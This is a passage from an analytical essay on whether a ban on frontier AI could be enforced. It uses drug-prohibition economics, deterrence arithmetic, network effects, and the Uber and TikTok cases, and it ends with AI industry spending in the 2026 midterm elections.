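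The need to train a model at a single site is less of a constraint than it used to be. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites linked by a network thousands of kilometres long. Spreading out the run would help a company that could not get enough electricity in one place, but it would not help anyone hide the training, since each site would still need about 400 megawatts.

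Training on small groups of chips in many places, linked by ordinary internet connections, would be a more serious problem for inspectors. At the end of 2025 Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, estimated that the largest projects of this kind used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. But their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years, though the projects would need far more chips than they have ever had.

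They would reach the draft treaty's limits much sooner. A thousandth of a frontier run is roughly 10^23 operations, which would already require the inspectors' permission, and a year's growth at the same rate would take the largest projects past the ceiling of 10^24. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so it would forbid such projects even if every site had fewer than 16 chips. The authorities would then have to find many small sites instead of one large one. Belfield says his own proposals for controlling chips would be much less compelling if distributed training advanced significantly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might have to fall from 16 chips to 8, but they also say chips become harder to round up as the limit falls.

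## Profit and punishment: what the drug trade shows

If inspectors cannot find every small group of chips, a ban also has to make people unwilling to use any they have hidden. Critics doubt that any penalty could do this. Dealers keep selling drugs despite long prison sentences because the trade is profitable, and critics argue that AI is even more profitable. Economists have studied how people weigh profit against punishment since the 1960s, and much of their evidence comes from the illegal drug trade.

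### When breaking the law pays

The usual starting point is *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. In his account, criminals have the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

Suppose an offence brings a gain of V if nobody detects it. The authorities catch the offender with probability p, and then they confiscate the gain and impose a penalty worth F. On average, the offence is worth (1 − p)V − pF. Someone who cares only about the average will therefore obey the law when

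p > V / (V + F)

If the penalty equals the gain, the authorities have to catch more than half of offenders. If the penalty is nine times the gain, they need to catch only just over one in ten.

In Becker's own version, a caught offender keeps the gain and pays the penalty out of it. Deterrence then requires p > V/F, so even certain capture deters nobody if the penalty is smaller than the gain. The version with confiscation fits a hidden AI project better, because the police could seize the chips and the model, though they could not recover money the developer had already spent or copies already sent elsewhere.

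A government can satisfy either condition by catching more offenders or by punishing them more harshly. Harsher punishment looks cheaper, because catching more offenders means paying for more police officers and judges. Becker notes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to convict few criminals and punish them severely. But he also reports that people with judicial experience generally think certainty of capture deters more than severity, and American data on seven serious crimes usually supported this view. In his theory, people who dislike risk respond more to severity, so this pattern implies that the offenders liked taking risks. The 20-year sentence in Sanders and Casar's bill might therefore deter a cautious executive more than a founder who has staked everything on a start-up, since the founder may also like taking risks.

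### How a ban can enrich the sellers who escape

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, extended this reasoning from a single offender to a whole market. Suppose a drug costs c per unit to supply and sells for P. The police seize each unit with probability p, and the dealer then also suffers a penalty of F. For every unit shipped, the dealer expects to take in (1 − p)P and to lose c + pF. If anyone can enter the trade, competition pushes the price down until the two amounts are equal, so that

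P = (c + pF) / (1 − p)

The full model also counts what dealers spend on avoiding the police, which raises the price further.

Suppose a drug costs 10 per unit to supply and would sell for 10 if it were legal. If the police seize a fifth of it and the penalty is 30 per seized unit, the penalty averages 6 per unit supplied, and the price rises to (10 + 6) / 0.8, or 20. How much less people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price rises by one per cent. Becker and his co-authors say that no estimate for illegal drugs is reliable, but most are around −0.5. At that elasticity, doubling the price cuts the quantity by about 29 per cent. Users then pay twice as much per unit for 71 per cent as many units, so their total spending rises by about 41 per cent.

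The ban has reduced drug use, but it has also brought more money into the trade. The average dealer is no better off, because the extra money only makes up for seizures and punishment. But a dealer the police never catch makes a profit of 10 on every unit. If the government raises the penalty from 30 to 70, the price rises to 30 and people use fewer drugs, but this dealer gets richer, making 20 on every unit.

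With an elasticity of −1.5, the first doubling of the price would instead cut the quantity by 65 per cent and total spending by 29 per cent. Most customers' demand for illegal frontier AI would probably be closer to this second case. An addict has few substitutes for heroin, but a company could use the best legal model instead of a forbidden one, and the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute would leave existing models in service. But some buyers would have no legal substitute. A criminal group that wanted a model better at hacking than anything its victims had might pay a great deal for an illegal one.

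The paper criticizes the drug war. Becker and colleagues calculate that, with a demand elasticity of −0.5, enforcement is worth its cost only if drug use harms the rest of society by more than twice the value that users get from it. They also argue that a heavy tax on legal drugs could cut consumption by more than even an efficient ban. Supporters of an AI ban could accept the first test, since the extinction they fear would outweigh any benefit to users. A tax would not help them much, because companies that could afford it could still build superintelligence.

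### What enforcement has done to drug prices

Cocaine shows how much a ban can add to a product's price. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) gives the price of a pure kilogram as $800 at a Colombian farm, $2,400 at the port of export, $19,000 for a Los Angeles importer, and $122,000 on the American street. The Beckley Foundation (2016) puts the mark-up from farm to consumer at about 15,800 per cent for cocaine and 16,800 per cent for heroin, compared with 413 per cent for coffee.

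Most of the cocaine mark-up pays people for taking risks. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that in 1990 the risk of prison accounted for 24 per cent of the cost of supplying cocaine and the risk of violence for 33 per cent, while the cost of the drug as it left Colombia accounted for 1 per cent. A courier company would fly a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but smuggling a kilogram of cocaine added about $13,500 to its price. An opinion article in Scientific American makes the same point with cannabis, whose price per unit of THC, its main active ingredient, fell sharply after legalisation. The mark-ups somewhat exaggerate the effect of prohibition, because a government that legalised cocaine would presumably tax it.

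A drug seller's risk adds most to the price per gram when he handles small amounts. Caulkins and Reuter imagine a smuggler who demands 100 times as much pay as a street dealer for the risk he runs. He handles 1,000 times as much cocaine, so his risk adds only a tenth as much to the price of each gram. An illegal AI developer could spread the pay he demands for his risk over even more sales, since one model can serve millions of people. But each new customer might also lead the police to him.

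#### Does tougher enforcement raise prices further?

Banning drugs makes them much more expensive, but governments have gained surprisingly little from enforcing the ban more strictly. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller was more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985. Over the same period, the price of cocaine fell by three-quarters. Pollack and Reuter reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014) and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices. They warn that the studies are few, have serious problems, and mostly cover established markets.

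One reason may be that the police seize drugs when they are still cheap to replace. If seizures raised the price of imported heroin from $50,000 to $75,000 a kilogram and dealers passed on only the extra $25,000, a street price of $500,000 would rise by 5 per cent. Aziani (2026), in a review of Reuter's work, credits this kind of finding with helping to turn drug policy away from interdiction. The question is still open, because some price data suggest that street prices rise in proportion to import prices, which would make the increase 50 per cent.

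Dealers are also easy to replace. About a million Americans sell cocaine in a given year, according to Caulkins and Reuter, so a metropolitan area of a million people might have 3,300 sellers. A large police operation arrests a few hundred of them.

Neither problem would be as serious for a ban on frontier AI. Chips are among the largest costs of building a frontier model, so making them harder to get would raise the price of a model far more than destroying coca leaves raises the price of cocaine. Only a handful of organisations could build one, and in this respect LSD may be a better comparison than cocaine. Caulkins and Reuter cite one account in which the American supply of LSD dried up around 2001 because the authorities had imprisoned a few key producers.

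A sudden shortage can also last for a while. In Australia, the price of pure heroin tripled in 2001 and was still double its earlier level two years later. Caulkins and Reuter think intercepted shipments are the most plausible cause, though other researchers disagree. Prices usually return to normal within a year or two after such a shock.

Caulkins and Reuter also suspect that enforcement is better at keeping a new drug from becoming popular than at shrinking an existing market. They find no clear case of police turning a mass market back into a small one. It is hard to test whether enforcement keeps new drugs from becoming popular, because a drug that never caught on leaves little for researchers to study. If Caulkins and Reuter are right, a ban on superintelligence, which nobody yet sells, would be easier to enforce than a ban on the chatbots that people already use.

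#### The latest figures

In 2024 an estimated 331 million people used drugs, or 6.2 per cent of everyone aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). That was 34 per cent more than ten years earlier, although Chloé Carpentier, who heads drug research at the United Nations, said better data and a larger population explain part of the rise. AsiaOne's *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (2026) reports that cocaine production quadrupled within a decade to about 4,100 tonnes, while the drug became purer and cheaper.

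Governments kept enforcing their drug laws. UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports that cocaine seizures in Western and Central Europe rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, though larger seizures may partly reflect a larger trade. Courts worldwide convicted about 2.2 million people of drug offences in 2024, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026), or roughly one conviction for every 150 people who used drugs. This ratio understates the risk of dealing, because the police catch a larger share of sellers than of users, but it gives an idea of how many people a drug law has to be enforced against.

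The Taliban's ban on opium is an exception. AsiaOne reports that Afghan production collapsed in 2023 and has not recovered, making heroin scarcer. A government that controls the fields can evidently stop farmers from growing a profitable crop, at least for some years. But users did not necessarily stop taking opioids. New synthetic opioids, some stronger than fentanyl, may be replacing some of the missing heroin, especially in Europe.

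#### The "iron law" of prohibition

Some analysts see a general rule in substitutions like this one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sums it up as "the harder the law enforcement, the harder the drug". Smugglers prefer stronger drugs because they can fit more doses in the same space, just as bootleggers in the 1920s preferred spirits to beer. The institute blames this "iron law of prohibition" for fentanyl replacing heroin as the main cause of American overdose deaths.

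Undark (2023) reports mixed evidence for the law. Keith Humphreys, a professor of psychiatry at Stanford, told the magazine that legal cannabis has also become more potent, which enforcement cannot explain. QOSHE's *‘Narconomics,’ not prohibition, is behind the rise in synthetic drugs* (2025), an opinion piece by Jim Crotty, calls the law "deeply flawed" and attributes the rise to economics. The two explanations overlap, since a drug that is cheap to make and needs little space would appeal to traffickers at any level of enforcement. Stricter border checks probably add to its appeal, but nobody has shown by how much.

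A limit on compute could have a similar effect on AI by encouraging developers to get more ability out of each chip. They already try to do this because chips are expensive, much as cannabis growers bred stronger plants even when they faced no threat of arrest. A ban would give hidden developers a stronger reason to economise on chips, but it would also remove most of the money and researchers now devoted to the problem.

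### What AI developers earn

The drug trade largely supports the critics' claim that people keep supplying banned goods when they are profitable. It is less clear that frontier AI is profitable for its developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in November 2025 that the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments equal about 70 years of revenue at that rate, so the company is counting on very fast growth.

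According to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), chip companies have already earned a great deal from the AI boom, but basic questions remain about how the companies that build models and applications will become profitable.

The hope of future profit is enough incentive to build frontier AI, but a business that relies on that hope looks fragile under a ban. A company that spends heavily while it waits for growth needs investors, who will want to see its accounts. It also needs suppliers who will sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and customers who can buy openly.

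### What a lawbreaker could keep

A legal AI company has a strong incentive to spend money opposing a ban, because a ban would destroy its business. Once a ban is in force, the incentive to break it depends only on the profit that could still be made in secret. Critics overstate their case if they use the legal industry's revenue to measure both incentives.

Drug dealers can keep most of their business under a ban because they sell small packets for cash. The ban also creates much of their profit margin, as the $800 kilogram shows. A hidden AI developer would lose nearly all of its customers, along with its cloud contracts and access to capital markets. It could not advertise for staff or sue a supplier that cheated it.

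An online business can sometimes operate illegally for a while. The Brussels Times' *The cost of control* describes Silk Road, a hidden website that Ross Ulbricht launched in 2011, where strangers could trade drugs. Customers rated the sellers, and the site held each payment until the goods arrived, so buyers and sellers could trade without relying on courts or threats of violence. But the FBI arrested Ulbricht in 2013. He also didn't have to hide thousands of chips, as an illegal frontier AI developer would.

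The deterrence condition shows roughly how much the loss of open business matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier project is worth $100 billion to a developer who isn't caught, and that the penalty costs a caught developer the equivalent of $10 billion. To deter the developer, the authorities would need a better than 91 per cent chance of catching it. If the project keeps only 5 per cent of its value when hidden, the gain falls to $5 billion and the chance needed falls to 33 per cent. The following table, also based on invented figures, shows the chance needed under a wider range of assumptions.

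| Gain if undetected | Penalty of $1 billion | Penalty of $10 billion | Penalty of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$100 billion** | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| **$30 billion** | 97% | 75% | 38% |
| **$5 billion** | 83% | 33% | 9% |

Inspectors would also have more time to find a frontier AI project than police have to catch a drug sale. A sale takes a minute, but an AI developer has to gather chips, train the model and then use it for long enough to earn something. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of finding the project in any given month, the chance that they had found it would pass 33 per cent after four months and 91 per cent after almost two years.

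#### Profit without customers

A developer may not need customers. CNAS lists four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own internal use. A company can, for example, use a model to target its advertisements better. CNAS warns that internal use may be hard for outsiders to see and create dangers that governments struggle to manage. A hidden developer could use a model to trade shares, or to write software and sell it as the work of its human staff. If internal use preserved 30 per cent of the value in the invented example, the chance of capture needed to deter the developer would rise from 33 to 75 per cent.

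But secret income leaves traces. A share trader needs a broker and has to explain the profits to the tax authorities. The developer would also have to buy the chips with its own money, since it could not tell investors what they were for. The most plausible offender is therefore a large company that already owns legal data centres and runs a forbidden project inside one of them. Such a company also has the most to lose. If the penalty is the "corporate death penalty" in Sanders and Casar's bill, a 3 per cent chance of being caught would deter a company worth $1 trillion that hoped to make $30 billion in secret. This assumes that its managers put the company's survival before their own ambitions.

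#### Companies with little to lose

A small company is harder to deter with fines. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they put in, so a fine larger than the company's assets has no extra effect on them. Becker and colleagues note that some illegal suppliers are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay a large fine, so the state has to use prison or another costly punishment. In the invented example, a shell company with $1 billion to lose and $5 billion to gain would obey the law only if its chance of being caught were above 83 per cent.

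Supporters of a ban can answer that a shell company with no assets could not build a frontier model. If the project needed $4 billion worth of chips and the police could seize them, the total loss would be $5 billion, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the project would fall to 50 per cent. The law can also punish people as well as companies, as Sanders and Casar's bill does. Becker points out that people who could earn more outside prison lose more income by being in it, and that better legal incomes reduce crime. AI researchers are well paid, and most could find legal work on permitted systems. Any researcher on the project could also report it to the police.

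A founder who expects a superintelligence to obey him might value it above any sum of money, and might also assume that no court could punish him once it worked. As the gain he expects grows without limit, the chance of capture needed to deter him approaches 100 per cent, and no realistic penalty is enough. The authorities would have to find the project and stop it before it succeeded. Controls on chips matter much more for stopping him than the length of the prison sentence, though the threat of prison might still scare off the employees he needs.

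### Would a ban leave the work to less careful developers?

Some critics think a ban would be worse than useless because it would remove the most responsible developers first. Becker and colleagues observe that most legal brewers and distillers left the trade when the United States prohibited alcohol, and that companies more skilled at evading or bribing the police replaced them. The Brussels Times adds that illegal trade favours closed organisations with a strict hierarchy, because any outside partner might inform on them.

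A hidden AI laboratory would have similar reasons for secrecy. It could hardly invite outsiders to test its models or publish its safety research, and it would be in a hurry, since every month would increase its chance of getting caught. Researchers who took the danger seriously would mostly obey the ban, so those who stayed would tend to be the ones who dismissed the danger. Before the ban took effect, some companies might rush to finish their most ambitious projects, while others might behave better, hoping to persuade legislators that a milder law would be enough.

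Supporters can accept most of this and still favour a ban, because less careful developers would also have fewer resources. Bootleggers could replace the brewers because alcohol is easy to make. A hidden laboratory with far fewer chips would find it much harder to overtake today's leading companies, although it could start from any model already released. Governments could also let safety researchers keep working at supervised sites, much as weapons scientists do classified research.

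The overall risk depends on how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence and how likely it is to end in catastrophe if they do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without a ban somebody has an 80 per cent chance of building one and that careful developers have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The overall risk is then 16 per cent. If hidden developers are three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, a ban reduces the overall risk only if it brings the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence below about 27 per cent. A ban that cut that chance to 10 per cent would lower the overall risk to 6 per cent, but one that cut it only to 40 per cent would raise the overall risk to 24 per cent.

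Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that careful developers are much safer. He expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. If he is right, hidden developers could not be three times as dangerous as the present ones, and even a ban that some developers evaded would reduce the risk. The objection is stronger for people who think the leading companies have a good chance of building superintelligence safely.

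## Network effects and the political cost of a ban

Critics expect AI to be even harder to suppress than drugs, partly because of network effects. A gram of cocaine is worth about the same to its buyer however many other people take the drug, but a telephone becomes more valuable to its owner as more people get one. If AI resembles the telephone, every new user gives existing users another reason to resist a ban.

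### Four effects that share a name

People use "network effect" for four different things: the value users get from other users, what a company learns from its users' data, economies of scale, and complementary investment.

In the strict sense, a product has a network effect if people want it because others have it. Hagiu and Wright (2021) describe two forms in *Data-enabled learning*. Members of a social network want to reach each other, and buyers and sellers on a marketplace each want more of the other group. AI has little of either so far, since a chatbot can answer a medical question as well for its first user as for its hundred-millionth. But programmers prefer to write add-ons for popular models, and AI agents that trade with one another could create a stronger effect. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) treats language models as platforms, where the winner tends to take the whole market,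 but it relies on older theories of platforms and concedes that rapid technical progress prevents any company from dominating for long.

A company can also use data from its customers to improve its product. Hagiu and Wright count this as a network effect only if what the company learns from one customer helps the others. A developer that trains a model on millions of conversations may learn something useful to everyone. A chatbot that remembers one person's projects becomes more useful only to that person, like a smart thermostat that adapts to its owner. This makes it harder for that person to switch.

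Even when data from some users helps others, Hagiu and Wright think it protects a leading company less than a true network effect would. A rival can buy data or write a better algorithm, but it can't buy the other users who make a network valuable. The benefit of more data often levels off after relatively few customers, and the company has to keep working to get that benefit. A hidden AI developer would lack the data that a large public service collects, but it would have some ways to make up for the loss.

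Economies of scale are much stronger in AI. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that these economies may push the market for large models towards a few companies. A developer pays to train a model once and can then serve each additional customer fairly cheaply. A hidden developer selling to the public would therefore need many customers to recover its training costs. To take invented figures, if training costs $2 billion and each customer brings in $200 a year after running costs, the developer needs 10 million customers to recover its money within a year, and it could hardly keep a service of that size secret.

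Complementary investment is what people build around a product, such as the software that uses a model, the habits staff have learned for working with it, and the data centres that run it. Its owners lose money if the government bans the product, whether or not they care how many other people use it. AI has attracted a great deal of this investment, which gives companies a reason to lobby against a ban. CNAS also warns that one AI provider could become "too big to fail", which would weaken the government's power over it.

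### How easily customers change models

If AI had strong network effects, customers would gather on one model and stay there. Fradkin (2025) tested this in *Demand for LLMs* with data on 249 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. When a better model came out in early 2025, its usage jumped and then settled within a few weeks. Popular programming and chat apps each used models from several companies.

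Some customers were loyal, though. Two large programming apps used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than any other model, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much and scored higher on a programming benchmark. Fradkin could not tell whether this loyalty came from qualities the benchmark missed, from the brand, or from how the apps had built Claude into their tools. OpenRouter's customers probably switch more than most, because the service makes switching easy and its data leave out people who use the ChatGPT app.

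*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a survey of people who use chatbots directly, in which 82.4 per cent of respondents used at least two models and 52.9 per cent used at least three. The respondents knew more about technology than the public does, so the figures for ordinary users are probably lower.

Customers who switch easily may still insist on the best models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, which are available only through a company's service, handled about 80 per cent of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (words or parts of words), against $0.23 for open-weight models that performed about 90 per cent as well. At least one company, the start-up Lindy, reportedly made that saving by moving all its work from Claude to the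 Chinese model DeepSeek.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that overall demand responds little to price, although hobbyists look for bargains. If so, fewer customers would settle for a weaker legal model than the number of substitutes suggests, and an illegal model could sell for a high price. But the study compares different models, and expensive ones may be popular because they are better. Fradkin points out that measuring the response to price would require observing how use of the same model changes when its price changes.

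### The arithmetic of critical mass

A simple model shows what a true network effect would do under a ban. Suppose a product is worth a to someone who uses it alone, and that each additional user adds b to its value for everyone. With n users it is worth a + bn to each of them. Using it costs k, which includes money, effort and legal risk. People join if

a + bn ≥ k

so the product is worth having only once the number of users reaches

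n = (k − a) / b

Economists call this number the critical mass. If the network is smaller, people leave, which makes it less valuable to those who remain, and they leave too. If it is larger, it attracts newcomers and grows.

With a = 2, b = 0.1 per million users and k = 10, the critical mass is 80 million users. If a ban adds enough risk and inconvenience to raise k to 20, the critical mass rises to 180 million.

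| Users | Value to each user | Legal product (cost of 10) | Banned product (cost of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 7 | Users leave | Users leave |
| 100 million | 12 | Users stay | Users leave |
| 200 million | 22 | Users stay | Users stay |

The same law that destroys a network of 100 million people fails against one of 200 million, and legislators would also find it harder to pass. In a legal network of 100 million, each user has a net gain of 2 units, or 200 million in total. In a network of 200 million, each has a net gain of 12, or 2.4 billion. Doubling the network therefore multiplies what its users would lose from a ban by twelve.

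A network that starts in secret has to attract 180 million people before it is worth joining, and it can't advertise. Secrecy may also make each additional user less valuable, because members have trouble finding one another. If b falls to 0.05, the critical mass doubles to 360 million.

For AI, however, a matters much more than b. Suppose a chatbot is worth 12 to someone working alone, and other users add nothing to that value. That person will use it if the cost is 10 and give it up if the cost is 20, whatever anyone else does. A criminal who values it at 25 will use it at either cost. Because AI's network effects are weak, critics of a ban can't count on users to keep attracting more users, and supporters can't count on hidden AI use dying out because there are few other users.

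### File-sharing and online drug markets

Everyone in the model is identical, but real networks often start among a few enthusiasts who need less persuading. File-sharing services had a true network effect, because each user added songs that others could copy. Napster launched in 1999 and had tens of millions of users by 2001, when American courts ordered it to keep copyrighted music off its service. It shut down that summer and later went bankrupt.

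Its users moved to services such as Kazaa and then BitTorrent, which didn't depend on one company's central index. The measurement firm BigChampagne estimated that about nine million people were on such networks at any moment in 2005. The American record industry took legal action against more than 30,000 people, a tiny fraction of those who shared files. In the model, the law hardly raised k. The software was free, the risk to each user was small, and an illegal network could easily reach the size it needed. Cheap legal streaming probably did more than the lawsuits to win people back.

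Drug buyers and sellers face more serious penalties, and they too have rebuilt their networks. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) traced Bitcoin payments made between 2011 and 2019 through 31 hidden markets, most of which sold drugs or other illegal goods. Twenty-four of the markets closed. The police raided nine, the administrators of twelve ran off with their customers' money, and three closed voluntarily.

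Total trade on the hidden markets recovered within nine days of a closure on average, with a median of three. Within five days, the number of users trading elsewhere had reached 85 per cent of the number the researchers would normally have expected to return to the closed market. The typical user who moved had traded about ten times as much as the typical user who stopped, so the closures mainly drove away small customers. About two thirds of those who moved in the first week chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade, as people do when buyers want to be where the sellers are.

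Some traders didn't need a new market when theirs closed. *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021) found that many pairs of users who began dealing directly while trading on the same market continued after it closed, though the payment records did not include what they were buying.

Even so, these markets stayed small. ElBahrawy and colleagues cite an estimate that hidden markets were selling $170 million to $300 million of drugs a year in early 2016, while estimates for the whole illegal drug trade run to hundreds of billions. The hidden markets' total volume also began to fall at the end of 2018. A drug market can survive with a few thousand buyers and sellers, so it doesn't need to grow nearly as large as a legal shopping site.

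Users of a banned AI service could presumably switch just as fast if another one were available. But a frontier developer is much harder to replace than a website, so the resilience of the drug markets is mainly evidence about the trade in finished models.

### How Uber's users protected it

Popularity can also protect a product from the law while it is still sold openly. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) studies companies whose business plan includes changing the law. Some enter a market where their service is or may be illegal, grow until they are "too big to ban", and then ask their users for help.

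Uber is the best-known example. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit its growth in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car. Uber invited users who pressed it to sign a petition, and city hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan. In Virginia, where officials had ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible. Within 48 hours of Uber hiring a team of lobbyists there, the state's transport secretary told officials to leave the drivers alone.

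New York had increased its taxi licences from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter use the term "disruptive regulation" for the general pattern in which a company first ignores the existing rules and officials then write separate ones for it. But Uber's protection was limited. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars, though it let those already on the road continue.

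AI companies have some of Uber's advantages. Barry and Pollman think the tactic works best for a company that deals with its users often, knows a lot about them and can easily message them. It also helps to have both affluent customers, whose wishes have more influence on American policy, and ordinary workers with sympathetic stories. A company with a popular chatbot meets all these conditions.

A company can treat a small fine as a business expense, but its executives fear prison. Barry and Pollman report that mobile-payment firms have been more cautious because some states imprison people for transferring money without a licence. City and state laws are also easier to fight than national ones, because a company can choose where to fight and spend less in each place. Sanders and Casar's bill would apply nationally and carry prison sentences, so it would make Uber's approach difficult once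 it was in force. Until then, AI companies can fight the bill openly, since their business is still legal.

Legal scholars disagree about whether this kind of pressure is good for democracy. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that it offers "overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback." That is plausible for taxis, because people can try the new service and the city can reverse its decision. Barry and Pollman describe an exception, in which a town's voters support a polluting company because the dirty water flows to other cities. Superintelligence fits this exception well, because users' enthusiasm is poor evidence about a product whose main danger falls on people who don't use it.

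### What happened to the TikTok ban

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law forbidding American app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The government feared that China could use the app to collect data or manipulate what people saw. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for all 170 million.

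TikTok tried Uber's tactic and made things worse for itself. It warned users of a "total ban", and they flooded Congress with calls. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) reports that a House committee then approved the bill 50 to 0, partly out of anger at the campaign. The full House passed the measure 360 to 58, and the Senate passed it 79 to 18.

TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court accepted that the law burdened speech but found that it served an important interest in protecting Americans' data, which was unrelated to what people said on the app. A court might respond similarly to an AI company that called its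 model's answers protected speech, though the Supreme Court stressed TikTok's particular features.

The ban worked at first. TikTok went dark for about 12 hours, Apple and Google removed it from their app stores, and Oracle and Akamai, which hosted it, cut it off. Oracle and Akamai restored it that evening. *The TikTok Ban Withers Away* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that Donald Trump's campaign had assured them they would face no liability. Trump became president the day after the ban took effect and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google returned the app to their stores in February.

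The law allowed a single 90-day extension, but only if the president certified that a sale was well under way. Trump did not claim that it was, and he kept renewing his own order. His attorney general told the companies in writing that they had "committed no violation" and gave up any claims against them, including on behalf of future administrations. Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* compares this to the "dispensing" power, the authority to excuse people from a law in advance.

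The dispute ended in January 2026, when ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle and two investment firms own 45 per cent and ByteDance keeps nearly 20 per cent. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year. ByteDance also licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, and KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports that a ByteDance-controlled company still runs TikTok's American advertising and online shopping. Trump declared that the deal met the law's requirement to end any "operational relationship".

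#### Popularity and the rule of law

TikTok's users failed to stop Congress from passing the law, and a few companies were able to enforce it within hours, but politicians then let it go unenforced. Rozenshtein, a law professor who supported the ban, thinks Republicans didn't want to cross Trump, while Democrats became sensitive to complaints from constituents who loved the app. The app's popularity was therefore only part of the reason, but it made it easy for politicians in both parties not to enforce the law.

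Nobody could force the president to enforce the ban. Rozenshtein explains that a rival app or a worried user would have struggled to get a court to hear a case, because American courts don't let private parties demand that the government prosecute someone else. Congress could have objected but did not.

Fuller's account of the rule of law requires officials to apply a law as written. A government that suspends a law whenever its target is popular fails that test and also gains power over the companies involved. In *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (2025), Rozenshtein warns that the president could resume enforcement at any time and expose some of the world's largest companies to ruinous penalties. The attorney general's promises might not bind a later president, and the government has said it has five years to bring a case.

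The same could happen with a ban on frontier AI. A president might leave it unenforced for a laboratory that helped the armed forces and threaten one that refused. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War makes this a realistic worry. Legislators could reduce the risk by letting state governments enforce the ban too. They could also write it narrowly enough that ordinary users lost nothing, since the pressure on Congress over TikTok came from people who already used the app every day.

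### Who would defend AI in an election

AI has enough users to form a powerful lobby. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, though most of them live outside the United States and can't vote there. Many Americans also have savings in AI companies. A 2025 Gallup poll found that about 62 per cent of American adults own shares, and Nvidia alone made up around 8 per cent of the S&P 500 late that year. If a ban halved Nvidia's share price, an S&P 500 index fund would lose about 4 per cent of its value, before counting any losses on other companies.

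Most of those losses would fall on the wealthy, since the richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares. That might make a ban easier to defend publicly but harder to pass. Barry and Pollman cite research finding that American laws are hard to change, and are most likely to change when high earners want them to.

#### What the industry's money bought

The industry has used its wealth to seek political influence through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that these super PACs aim to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who push them. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company.

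Leading the Future's main target in the 2026 primaries was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Together, Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, spent $50.7 million in those primaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, $21.3 million of this went on supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

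By autumn the networks had become more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change to a backlash among voters of both parties. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, although it had $34 million in hand. Its caution didn't help much in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of the cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million and finds that most of their spending in competitive races backed losing candidates.

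The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Republican candidates might have lost even without the AI industry's support. None of these contests was a vote on a ban. The results do suggest that money can't easily make AI popular, but a large campaign against one legislator may still frighten other legislators.

#### What voters say about AI

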